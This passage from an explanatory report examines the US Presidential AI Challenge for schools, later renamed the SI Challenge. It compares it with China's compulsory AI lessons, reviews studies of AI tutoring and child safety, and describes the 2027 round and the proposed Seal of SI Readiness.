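| Pre-kindergarten to grade 3 | 8 percent |

These are percentages of educators, not of students. The figures for older students are surprisingly high for a country that is supposed to be far behind, but they don't show how many students were taught about AI. In a district with 1,000 high school students, an educator could truthfully answer yes whether all of them took a ten-lesson unit on AI or only 50 took an elective and the rest got nothing. If every district taught only 50 in 1,000, the survey could show 100 percent even though only one student in 20 had learned about AI in class.

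The survey also doesn't show how long or how good the lessons were. Some districts created separate AI courses, while others added the topic to technology or media literacy classes. A single session on not using ChatGPT to cheat might count as an AI lesson. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank that explains how generative AI works, has complained that such lessons tend to hype AI and mention its drawbacks only briefly.

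Many American teachers also lack AI training. *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) reports that in the fall of 2025, half of teachers said they had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work. *In Rural Districts, AI Resources for Educators Are Scarce* (Stone, 2026) describes research at Texas Tech University that found such training may not be readily available in rural schools. The shortage of computers in China's countryside is a more basic obstacle, but in both countries teachers in remote places have less help than those in cities.

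The clearest difference is in the early grades. Beijing and Guangdong require lessons from first grade, at about age six, but only 8 percent of American educators reported any for children in third grade or below. It is unclear whether this is a disadvantage. The specialists Langreo interviewed favored starting early with lessons suited to children's ages, but schools also have to teach these children to read. Song Zefeng, a Beijing father who approves of compulsory AI lessons, told NPR that too much exposure isn't appropriate even in fifth and sixth grade.

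### Why the contest is the wrong comparison

Required hours set a minimum for every child in a place, including those with no interest in the subject. An optional contest attracts students who are already interested, or whose teachers are, and shows what the best of them can do. The most successful may spend far longer on AI than any school would require. A student who worked five hours a week during the Challenge's 21-week preparation period would have spent 105 hours, more than the compulsory minimum for a Beijing child over twelve years of school (96 class hours, or at most 72 clock hours).

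Comparing the Challenge with Chinese school lessons is therefore a misleading way to judge which country is ahead. The Challenge's 20,000 participants look few beside all the children in Beijing's schools, while IRIS, the winning navigation aid, looks advanced beside a lesson in which ten-year-olds make faces at a camera.

The Challenge is better compared with China's many competitions and exhibitions. In 2024 the ministry called for AI festivals, student exhibitions and other events to "discover outstanding AI talent," and in 2025 Beijing hosted an international AI olympiad. *教什么?怎么教?"人工智能+教育"系统推进* ("What to teach, and how?"; Wen and Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 500 Chinese schools have been designated as centers for AI education. China's compulsory lessons should be compared with ordinary lessons in American schools, about which much less is known.

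Whether the United States is behind therefore depends on what is compared. It is behind China's leading cities in requiring AI lessons, and almost certainly in teaching AI to young children. Neither country has published a count of the middle and high school students who get some AI instruction, so the share could be higher in either. There is even less evidence about which country's students understand AI better. If American students do lag, the contest could not have closed the gap, because it reached only one public school student in 2,500.

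### A test both countries could take

The best prospect for a fair comparison is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The 2029 round will include a new subject, Media and AI Literacy. Students will work in simulated online environments, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*. This should reveal more than asking students whether they feel confident about AI, since a student who believes every answer from a chatbot may feel very confident. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the test should cover.

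More than 90 countries and economies are expected to take part in PISA 2029, according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*. No list of them seems to be public yet, so it is uncertain whether the United States and China will both take the AI test. The OECD treats the test as a core part of the round in *PISA 2029 International Options* (2025), but countries have skipped PISA's special subjects before, as the United States did with creative thinking in 2022. Cost is unlikely to decide the matter for either government, since the OECD lists a base fee of €234,000 over three years, plus each country's own expenses.

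In 2018, mainland China took part only through Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, four of its richest regions, while the American sample represented the whole country. If China did the same in 2029, its results would leave out the rural schools where Chinese AI education is weakest. A fairer comparison would use national samples from both countries, or match the Chinese regions with a few wealthy American states.

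Another international study, the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), will test 13- and 14-year-olds in 2028. AI tasks will be part of a section on computational thinking that was optional in 2023 and is now for all participants, according to IEA (2025), the research association that runs the study. The United States took part in 2023 but mainland China did not, and the 2028 results can be used to compare the two countries only if China joins.

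Even a good test would not show by itself whether compulsory lessons work. A 15-year-old in Beijing who takes PISA in the spring of 2029 could have had four years of these lessons, a total of 32 class hours, or at most 24 hours of actual teaching. The same student may have spent hundreds of hours using AI at home. Researchers would also need to ask students in both countries how many AI lessons they had, what they did in them and how they use AI outside school. They could then compare students with similar backgrounds but different amounts of teaching. Either government could put the questions about lessons to a random sample of its students next term rather than wait until 2029.

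## Criticism of the contest and the evidence on AI in classrooms (June to November 2026)

Nobody seems to have tested what the contest's 20,000 participants learned. People arguing about the contest after the June ceremony therefore relied on experts' impressions and studies of other students. They also mixed up three questions: whether students learn about AI, whether they learn other subjects better with it, and whether AI is safe for young children.

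The Challenge mainly concerns the first question. It also relates to the second through teachers' projects and homework apps, and to the third through its elementary category. The answers can differ, since a student could learn exactly how a chatbot works and still get worse at mathematics by copying from one.

### Praise and doubts from the same people

Langreo and Prothero reported that Karim Meghji, head of CodeAI, the computer science nonprofit formerly called Code.org, was glad the contest got students "to actually start doing something." He said students need chances to tinker with AI. Lisa O'Masta, chief executive of the digital skills company Learning.com, liked that the contest presented winners "as builders and problem-solvers, as opposed to users of a tool."

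Both also had doubts. Meghji compared the contest to a physics course in which students read a book and then throw rocks in the air. "I feel like we threw rocks up in the air with the challenge," he said, and asked whether anyone had connected the throwing to foundational learning. O'Masta said many projects dealt with sensitive topics, for which students need to understand privacy, bias, accuracy and human oversight. She questioned whether the students had fully examined the risks. Several winning projects dealt with such topics, including the chatbot for bullied children and the tool that flags neglected houses.

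CodeAI and Learning.com provide lessons in the foundations, so they have an interest in saying students need them. Still, research on teaching suggests that Meghji asked the right question. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies and found that students generally understood more when they tried a problem before the teacher explained it than when the explanation came first. Throwing the rocks first can therefore work well, provided somebody explains the physics afterward. The contest's rules required no such lesson, before or after.

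The White House declined to comment on the broader concerns. Langreo and Prothero noted that the contest's guidebook included questions about appropriate and responsible use. But the rubrics gave student teams no separate points for responsibility, so the guidebook doesn't settle O'Masta's doubt.

By contrast, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, commended the First Lady two days after the ceremony for "fostering the responsible use of artificial intelligence" in *FLOTUS's Leadership is Advancing AI for America's Children* (Thayer, 2026). In November, Tracy Weeks of Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, told Giella that the company supports helping students and teachers become comfortable with AI. But she also described an "education paradox" in which schools must prepare children for a future with AI while limiting screen time and keeping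 them safe.

### Resistance from both parties

Some of the resistance came from the president's own party. Senators Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to investigate AI in schools. Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Josh Hawley of Missouri want to restrict how children use chatbots. Langreo and Prothero described both efforts, along with Utah's new law and a federal health advisory. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, covers New York City's rules and argues for different limits at different ages.

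| Measure | What it covers | Status | Possible effect on contest projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a federal audit | AI's effects on student achievement, teacher training and special education | GAO does not appear to have published any findings by early December | None directly |
| Utah law | Bans AI for grading and for "essential decisions" about students | Passed in 2026 | Teachers there could not use a grading tool, even a winning one |
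| New York City guidance | Bars AI from informing decisions on grading, discipline, placement, graduation, special education or counseling | Preliminary, from March 2026 | Outside apps need a privacy review |
| Advisory from the surgeon general's office | Warns about excessive screen use and chatbots as companions | Advice only, from May 2026 | A caution for any chatbot that children confide in |
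| Cruz and Hawley proposals | Children's access to chatbots | Neither appears to have become law by early December | Could restrict the same kind of chatbot |

None of these measures would stop students from building an image classifier or studying how one fails. Utah and New York City both restrict what adults may delegate to AI, which is separate from teaching children about it. The federal audit would examine whether AI improves learning, and might produce better evidence on that than the contest can.

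The chatbot proposals are the most relevant to a winning entry, Friendzone. Hawley's GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors. Its broad definition of a companion includes chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional support. Whether that would cover Friendzone depends on how the children who made it designed the conversations, but it is quite possible that Congress will eventually ban minors from using apps of the kind the White House honored.

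Parents were also pressing schools to cut back on technology in general. As the new school year began, some in Portland, Oregon, were looking for ways to reduce device use in class, according to Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*. Their complaint applies to a math game as much as to a chatbot, but it applies less to AI lessons that use paper or to a class that spends most of its time looking for insects outdoors.

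### The First Lady, the teachers' union and a school in North Carolina

The American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, objected more to the First Lady's vision of education than to the contest. East Wing Magazine's *Teachers' Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump's AI Advocacy* (2026) reported that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, criticized this vision after Melania Trump promoted the idea of a robot teacher in March.

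On April 4, the First Lady argued on the Fox News website that AI gives families access to "an elite education" (Trump, 2026, *AI could improve teaching and help deliver a world-class education*). She wrote that students in remote or poor communities could get expert explanations at any time, and that teachers would have more time for mentoring. She also said that AI "is not intended to replace teachers with humanoids," according to East Wing Magazine's *Melania Trump Defends Her Stance on AI and Education*.

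Weingarten was still not reassured a month later, when she argued in Fortune (2026) that the robot's appearance promoted education that is "easier to monetize, easier to control and easier to strip of its democratic purpose." Her claim about motive is hard to check. But she does not oppose all AI in schools. In July 2025 her union announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The disagreement is largely about who decides how schools use AI, and whether a teacher remains in charge.

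On September 15, Melania Trump visited Mountain View Elementary School in Jefferson, North Carolina. WSOC TV's *First Lady Melania Trump visits Ashe County elementary school* (2026) described the visit as part of her initiative on technology in schools. She met students, teachers and staff to discuss how they used AI in class. According to PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026), she said the United States must lead in AI.

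Neira (2026), in *Melania Trump's unexpected gift to elementary students sparks debate over AI*, reported that a gift Melania Trump brought for elementary students had started an argument about AI in the classroom. "I think they need to learn we need to lead," the First Lady said of the children.

The visit was long planned, but its timing made a political reading hard to avoid. The day before, President Trump had called the idea that AI needs more limits a "hoax," according to Binkley (2026) in *As AI debate flares, Melania Trump will tour a North Carolina school*. The day after, he was due at a rally elsewhere in the state for a Republican Senate candidate. The First Lady has been more cautious about AI than her husband. In September 2025 she asked leaders and parents to treat AI as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance." In November 2026, according to Giella,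 she said that people "need to be vigilant" and should not believe everything AI tells them.

National leadership is a weak reason to teach any particular lesson in elementary school. A ten-year-old at Mountain View will finish high school in about 2034, when the chatbots of 2026 will be long out of date. If the aim is to prepare that child for work, the school should favor knowledge that lasts, such as why a model fails on examples unlike its training data. Strong reading and mathematics will also be useful, whatever happens to AI.

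### Do students learn about AI?

The contest is most relevant to this question, and the best evidence on it comes from organized lessons. Researchers from MIT and their partners developed a workshop for middle school students that combined technical lessons with ethics and careers. *Integrating Ethics and Career Futures with Technical Learning to Promote AI Literacy for Middle School Students* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that most participants gained a general understanding of how AI works. They could also identify bias in machine learning and describe ways to reduce it. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group, but it suggests that children of this age can be taught the things O'Masta was worried about.

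The Challenge left that teaching to each team's supervising adult. One team might have had a computer science teacher who spent weeks on bias and testing, while another had a parent who only handled the forms and transport. Both could have earned a certificate. Regional judges questioned the winning teams, so a winning project gives some evidence of what its makers understood, but it gives none about the thousands of other participants.

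Organizers could find out by giving students a short test at registration and again at the deadline. One question might be how the background of a photograph can mislead an insect classifier. To measure the value of teaching the basics, organizers could offer an extra introductory course to a randomly chosen half of the teams that want one. If those teams did much better than the other half on the second test, Meghji's concern would be justified. If they did no better, either building a project teaches the basics by itself or the course needs improvement.

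### Do students learn other subjects better with AI?

Researchers have studied this question much more often, and the results depend heavily on what the AI does when a student gets stuck. The clearest warning comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with nearly a thousand math students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced it, and then they took a test without any help.

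The researchers assigned classes at random to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbooks and notes. Others could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest had a tutor version of the same model, with correct solutions and hints from teachers in its instructions and an order not to give the answer away. The table compares each AI group with the students who had no AI:

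| Help during practice | Practice score | Later score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Tutor version | 127 percent higher | About the same |

Suppose students without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 both in practice and on the test. Students with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and those with the tutor version 68 and 30. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think both AI groups were learning faster, when the chatbot group had learned less than the students without AI and the tutor group no more. The students in the chatbot group did not realize they had done worse.

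Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch," often by asking it for the solution. Kratsios had used the same word on television. In this experiment, whether students used AI as a crutch depended on about a page of instructions.

GPT-4 often got the problems wrong, but models in 2026 are far better at mathematics. This reduces the harm from wrong answers but makes copying more tempting, because students can be more confident that the answers are right.

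The result supports the design of Homework Helper, the Alcoa students' proposed app, which asks guiding questions. However, the tutor version in Turkey prevented the damage without raising unaided scores, so an app that refuses to give answers could make homework less frustrating but leave test results unchanged.

#### What happened with more supervision

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week after-school program in Benin City for several hundred students in their first year of senior secondary school. The students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. The researchers chose at random who could attend.

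Students with a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those without one, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The World Bank team equated the learning gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because students in the region learn little in an ordinary year.

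The comparison group got no after-school program, so the trial measured the combined effect of extra lessons, attentive teachers, a computer and the chatbot. To isolate Copilot's effect, researchers would need a third group with the same teachers and hours but no AI. The result is good evidence for the whole program, especially where students would otherwise get no extra help, but much weaker evidence for giving a student in Ohio a chatbot during a normal English class.

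Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi came closer to isolating the AI's effect in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). They worked with 165 students who were using Eedi's math platform at five British secondary schools. When students made a mistake, some chatted with a human tutor. Others got messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, and a human tutor checked each message before sending it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no editing.

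Students solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2 percent of the time after help from the supervised AI, compared with 60.7 percent after help from a human alone. That is promising, but the study was small, and the company that makes the model helped evaluate it. The study also provides little evidence of how students would do if no tutor read the AI's messages.

Studies of college students have had mixed results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned one topic in class and another at home from a carefully designed AI tutor. Their scores on tests taken right after the lesson rose more than twice as much with the tutor.

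*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. The study's researcher had found hints that a little AI-based math practice might help struggling middle school students. A course grade reflects months of effort, so an assistant could help with one lesson and still do harm if students come to rely on it.

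#### What the reviews add

Reading a few experiments closely is more useful than counting favorable papers. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that combine earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reported positive findings, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

Such a study can go wrong when journals publish only positive results, which is a common problem. If seven experiments on a tool that does nothing gave chance results of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their average would be zero. If journals published only the three positive results, the published average would be a benefit of 0.2.

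Stanford researchers therefore searched more than 800 papers for studies that can separate the effect of AI from other causes. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20, none of which measured effects on students in American K-12 schools. Many involved adults or a single short session. Students usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD found that gains often disappear and sometimes reverse.

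Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reported that the count had risen to 52 by November, including five studies of American K-12 students. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who wrote the update, still called the evidence sparse and warned against applying it to American schools in general.

Harvard's new resource for teachers draws on about 5,000 studies, so many that they must include a lot of weaker evidence. Its main message, Langreo reported, is that AI's effects vary with a child's age and the skill in question. *Navigating AI in schools is tough. A new project aims to help* (Boles, 2026) describes it as guidance on when AI helps learning and when it impairs it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) covers a research review that found some uses more promising than others, nearly all with caveats.

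A chatbot can help a student practice French conversation but can do harm when the student is supposed to be learning to write an argument. Ying Xu of Harvard told Children and Screens, a nonprofit, that some students let a chatbot do part of their thinking when one is available in class. They then miss the struggle that helps people learn.

The evidence that AI helps teachers is somewhat better, though whether students benefit from the time saved depends on how teachers use it. Fesler and colleagues found that teachers who used AI spent less time planning lessons without lowering the lessons' quality, and that AI feedback could help inexperienced tutors teach better. A January 2026 Brookings Institution report concluded that the risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, but it also cited a survey in which teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week, according to GBH (2026).

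The Brookings researchers also partly supported the First Lady's argument about access. They described a program that uses AI to help educate Afghan girls whom the Taliban have shut out of secondary school. Even a flawed tutor may be a large improvement for a girl with no teacher, but most American students already have teachers. Poorer districts may also be unable to afford the specialized tools that work better than an ordinary chatbot, so AI could widen the gap that the First Lady hopes it will close.

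### Is it safe for young children?

This question has the least evidence. None of the four experiments detailed above included elementary school students, and Fesler and colleagues found that causal studies had barely examined AI's effects on children's social and emotional development. Robert Grundmeier, a pediatrician at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the current situation a "natural experiment" in WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?*. He and his colleagues had gathered the early studies to identify benefits and risks at different ages, and they want more rigorous research.

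Until those exist, schools and parents have to rely on what is known about child development. The hospital's researchers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that young children may form the wrong idea of what a human relationship is like if they talk to machines that imitate one. They advised parents of young children to take part in every AI session and, if possible, to check the material first. They saw more opportunity for school-age children, as long as the children do not rely on the AI to do their learning for them.

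The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) advises more specifically that children's AI should stick to limited tasks and avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation. When a child raises an emotional problem, the system should direct the child to a trusted adult. The society also recommends that systems estimate a user's age, which could mean collecting more information about children to protect them. It suggests that schools can offer a safer place to experiment, with filters, monitoring and privacy protections.

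The contest followed some of this advice by requiring an adult to supervise elementary students who used AI tools. But supervision during a project does not make a finished app such as Friendzone safe for a child to use alone.

Robledo's insect lesson avoids most of these dangers. Second graders who train an image classifier don't talk to it, tell it secrets or ask it to do their homework, and photographs of beetles contain no personal information about classmates. A school that considers chatbots unsuitable for seven-year-olds can still teach them how a machine learns from examples.

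## The new name and the 2027 round (September to December 2026)

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence," or "SI," instead of "artificial intelligence." The government's official term for AI systems, including the insect classifiers that Robledo's second graders trained, is now "Super Intelligence." The contest got its new name about two weeks after the order.

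### What the September order requires

The order, formally titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), is Executive Order 14434, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's Push To Replace 'Artificial Intelligence' Reaches Melania's 2027 Student Competition* (2026). Agencies are to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the rest of the order applies only as far as the law allows. Teachers, state education departments and textbook publishers can keep writing "AI."

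The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to the definition of AI already in federal law, so the new term covers everything the old one did, including spam filters. Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the old one. That could eventually affect the contest, because if Congress chose a definition limited to the most advanced systems, the official term would no longer cover image classifiers or the decision trees that the first round allowed.

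Trump's main reason for the change is that the old name undersells the technology. According to the order, as quoted by Giella, today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence." A White House fact sheet gives a similar reason. A week before signing the order, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The old name dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College.

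The argument is about the most powerful systems, but the rule applies to all systems. Even if Trump is right about what the best models can do, others, such as spam filters, did not change in September.

He had also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence." The first got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The poll did not offer the old name as an option, so it does not show whether people wanted a new one. According to Stanciuc, the order mentions no other consultation.

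### What researchers mean by the word

Researchers usually use "superintelligence," written as one word, for AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Some forecasters expect it by about 2028, others not before the 2040s. Systems that meet the federal definition have existed for decades.

Much of the early reaction was about politics. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development." Stanciuc summed up the name change as "two new letters" and compared it with Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake.

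Technology executives were friendlier, at least in public. Trump signed the order after meeting some of them at the White House, and they signed an accord of their own, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Stanciuc lists six signatures, from leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Signing the accord did not oblige anyone outside government to use the new term. Tracy Weeks of Instructure still said "AI" when she praised the First Lady's program in November.

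Nobody seems to have studied whether the new term confuses students, but it could, because "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound identical. A student might hear that a federal agency uses super intelligence to sort its mail, and later that scientists fear superintelligence could endanger humanity. The student could reasonably conclude that the dangerous kind is already in use.

The name "SI Challenge" could also confuse students, because science teachers already use SI for the International System of Units, which includes the meter and the kilogram.

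A less obvious risk is that children will trust a program more if adults call it super intelligent. A researcher could test this in an afternoon by showing two groups of students the same wrong answer, labeled "AI" for one group and "SI" for the other, and comparing how many accept it. Meanwhile, a teacher can clear up most of the confusion by telling students that SI is the federal government's name for AI, including the simple kinds.

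### How the contest's own history changed

The first round's organizers had written that Trump's 2025 order "directed the establishment of the Presidential AI Challenge." In its introduction to the new round, ORISE writes that the same order established the "Presidential SI Challenge," a name that did not exist until 17 months after Trump signed the order. ORISE also leaves out the order's title, which contains the words "Artificial Intelligence." It explains the change of name further down, but a student who quotes only the first part will get the original name wrong.

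Another edit matters more for teaching. In the earlier version on the U.S. Department of Energy site, early training would "demystify this technology" and prepare young people for work. The new version still mentions preparing them for work, but no longer mentions demystifying AI. Kratsios had told the winners in June that AI "needs to be demystified." That was a good aim for a school contest, and a grander name makes it harder to achieve.

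Some of the old text seems to have been left in by accident. ORISE still describes the contest as taking place while the nation "celebrates 250 years of independence," although the anniversary was on July 4, 2026, three months before the launch.

### The October launch

Melania Trump launched the 2027 Presidential SI Challenge in mid-October. She said that tomorrow's breakthrough idea was already in a classroom, and that America's security, prosperity and world leadership depended on the next generation, according to Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026). The challenge is named for the year of its final, as was the first round, which the White House called the 2026 challenge.

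The table sets the new round, as ORISE's introduction and Giella describe it, beside the first:

| | First round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 26, 2025 | Mid-October 2026 |
| Who is invited | K-12 students, educators, mentors and community teams | The same |
| Student projects | Study, develop or use AI to address a community problem | Explore, develop or apply SI to address a community problem |
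| Teacher projects | Teaching about AI or with it | Teaching about SI or with it |
| Tracks | Proposal, working solution, and two for teachers | Not listed in the introduction |
| Who could compete for prizes | US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents | "All backgrounds and experience levels"; citizenship not mentioned |
| Prizes for national champions | $10,000 per older student or teacher, $10,000 per elementary group, White House ceremony | White House invitation and an award; cash not mentioned |
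| Project deadline | January 20, 2026 | Not listed in the introduction |
| Recognition for whole schools | None | First Lady Seal of SI Readiness |

The contest's name changed, and schools can now earn recognition as well as students and teachers. Students still apply AI to a local problem, teachers still enter their own projects, ORISE still publishes the details, and the winners still go to the White House. SI has the same legal definition as AI, so the new name alone is no reason to exclude a project that organizers would have accepted a year earlier.

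The rest of the first-round rules may not have carried over. The phrase "all backgrounds" could mislead families, because the White House also encouraged students of all backgrounds to enter the first round, but citizenship rules kept some of them from competing for championships. Teams may also want to check the scoring, which organizers changed twice in the first round.

Teams may also have less time. The first round opened 21 weeks before projects were due. If the new deadline also fell on January 20, teams that started at the launch would have about 14 weeks, some of which they would lose to Thanksgiving and the winter holidays.

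The White House and ORISE do not appear to have published sign-up figures for the new round by early December. The figure of more than 20,000 students in reports of the launch refers to the first round.

### The Seal of SI Readiness

The First Lady Seal of SI Readiness is the only substantial addition. Schools must sign up by December 18, 2026, and complete a series of milestones by April 30, 2027, Giella reports. ORISE says the seal is open to "eligible U.S. K-12 schools," which must submit evidence for the milestones. These range from simple tasks to complex ones.

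Accounts differ on who can earn the seal. ORISE describes an award for schools that complete the milestones, and Giella writes that "participating schools and students" can earn it. The First Lady said on television that schools chosen to compete could earn it, which might mean that a school must also have a team in the contest. Principals may want to clarify this before signing up, because finding a team, an adult supervisor and a project is a bigger commitment than reporting on what the school already does.

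The dates are also easy to mix up. December 18 is the sign-up date for schools that want the seal, while student teams with projects have a separate deadline. In the first round, news reports disagreed on whether the project deadline was in mid-December, late December or on January 20, according to Particle.news' *Melania Trump Launches Presidential AI Challenge for K-12, Registration Opens on AI.gov*.

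#### What an ordinary school might have to do

Suppose a public middle school with 500 students, 20 classes and 30 teachers wants the seal. The principal hears about it in early December and has less than two weeks to confirm that the school is eligible, choose someone to run the work and sign up. The school then has 19 weeks until April 30, or about 16 excluding winter and spring breaks.

The coordinator's first job is to go through the official milestones and mark the ones the school has already met. The milestones below are invented, but they are typical of what schools do when they prepare for a new technology:

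| Invented milestone | Evidence the school could send | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a policy on AI use | The policy | The school has rules |
| Train every teacher for two hours | Attendance sheets | Teachers were in the room |
| Teach every class three lessons on AI | Lesson plans and timetables | The lessons probably took place |
| Enter a team in the contest | The submitted project | A few students finished a project |
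| Test students before and after the lessons | Both sets of scores | Whether students know more than they did |

The training would take 60 hours of teachers' time, at two hours for each of 30 teachers. Three 45-minute lessons for each of 20 classes would take another 45 hours. Writing the policy would add 15 hours if five people met three times for an hour, and gathering the evidence might take 10. The total is 130 hours, or a little over four per teacher, not counting time spent supervising contest teams.

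A school with a technology coordinator can manage that. It could be too much for a rural school where the principal also teaches and drives the bus, even if one of its teachers explains AI very well. Unless the milestones allow for this, the seal will partly measure how much spare staff time a school has.

#### What the seal certifies

ORISE says the milestones let a school "establish or demonstrate a posture of 'SI readiness.'" A posture consists of arrangements such as rules, training and equipment. According to Alwihda Info's report of the launch, the seal has a more ambitious purpose, which is to reward schools that show rigorous progress in preparing students and teachers to use SI responsibly and competently.

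Showing progress requires measuring the same thing at least twice, and only the last of the five invented milestones would do that. A school could meet the other four without any student learning why a model fails on unfamiliar examples. ORISE describes the official milestones in terms of tasks, activities and evidence, and mentions no test of what students know. If the full list has no such test either, the seal will certify only that a school completed a program, though parents may take it as a sign that its students understand AI.

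Testing would add little to the work. Two ten-minute quizzes in each of 20 classes would take less than seven hours of class time, about 5 percent of the 130 hours. The second quiz should use different questions of equal difficulty, since students may remember the first set. If the average rose from 4 correct answers out of 10 to 7, the gain would be worth reporting to parents.

One reason to leave tests out is that a school that has never discussed AI needs rules and trained teachers before it can teach much, and the threat of poor scores might keep it from signing up. Another is that the federal government has to avoid seeming to dictate what schools teach. Organizers could address both concerns by asking schools to choose a short test, give it to students and report the results, with no minimum score. The seal would still be voluntary, and schools that took part would find out whether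 their lessons had worked.

The standard for readiness should also depend on the children's ages. If milestones measured how much technology a school uses, a school that gave every seven-year-old a chatbot account would count as more ready than one that taught machine learning with photographs of beetles.

### More money from the National Science Foundation

On October 27, NSF invited some of its current grant holders to apply for extra money to support the contest. Grant holders are eligible if they have an SI-related project in NSF's education directorate or an award from ExLENT, a program for hands-on learning in emerging technologies. The money is meant for developing practical lessons and giving more students early access to good ones.

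Existing grants are exempt from the new terminology, so a researcher with a grant for "AI literacy" has to realize that it counts as SI-related. The old term also appears in NSF's announcement, which cites last year's champion, Robledo, whose project is called "AI Insect Detectives."

NSF doesn't give an amount in its description of the offer. If it kept the first round's budget of almost $1 million and limit of $25,000 per request, it could again pay for about 40 awards.

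Timing is a bigger worry. Last year's deadline for requests, November 7, already left teams little time to use the money, and this year NSF published the offer only 11 days before the same date. Unless the contest deadline is later than January, much of the money could arrive when teams are nearly done, though it could still pay for lessons that teachers use after the contest.

As in the first round, schools cannot apply for the money themselves. NSF could make this round more informative than the last by asking every funded team, including those that win nothing, to report what its students learned. Monya Ruffin, acting head of the education directorate, said the contest can spark students' curiosity and "strengthen educators' comfort level" with SI. That comfort is useful, but it doesn't ensure that teachers will notice a chatbot's mistakes.

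### The First Lady's advice in November

Melania Trump promoted the new round on Fox Business on November 20. She said the winners would be invited to the White House to receive an award, and that she uses AI for research. She also told people to be vigilant and "not believe everything" that AI agents and chatbots tell them.

The warning fits what she told students in January about thinking beyond the first answer. Heeding it would also make a good milestone for the seal, because a school can measure whether students do. A teacher could give students ten statements from a chatbot, two of them false, and let them check the statements against books and reliable websites.

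The score would need two parts, one for false statements caught and one for true statements accepted. A student who accepts all ten statements misses both false ones, and a student who rejects all ten catches those two but wrongly rejects the eight true ones. A student who catches both false statements and accepts at least seven of the true ones has learned to check, which is more useful than general suspicion and much harder to learn from a poster about readiness.
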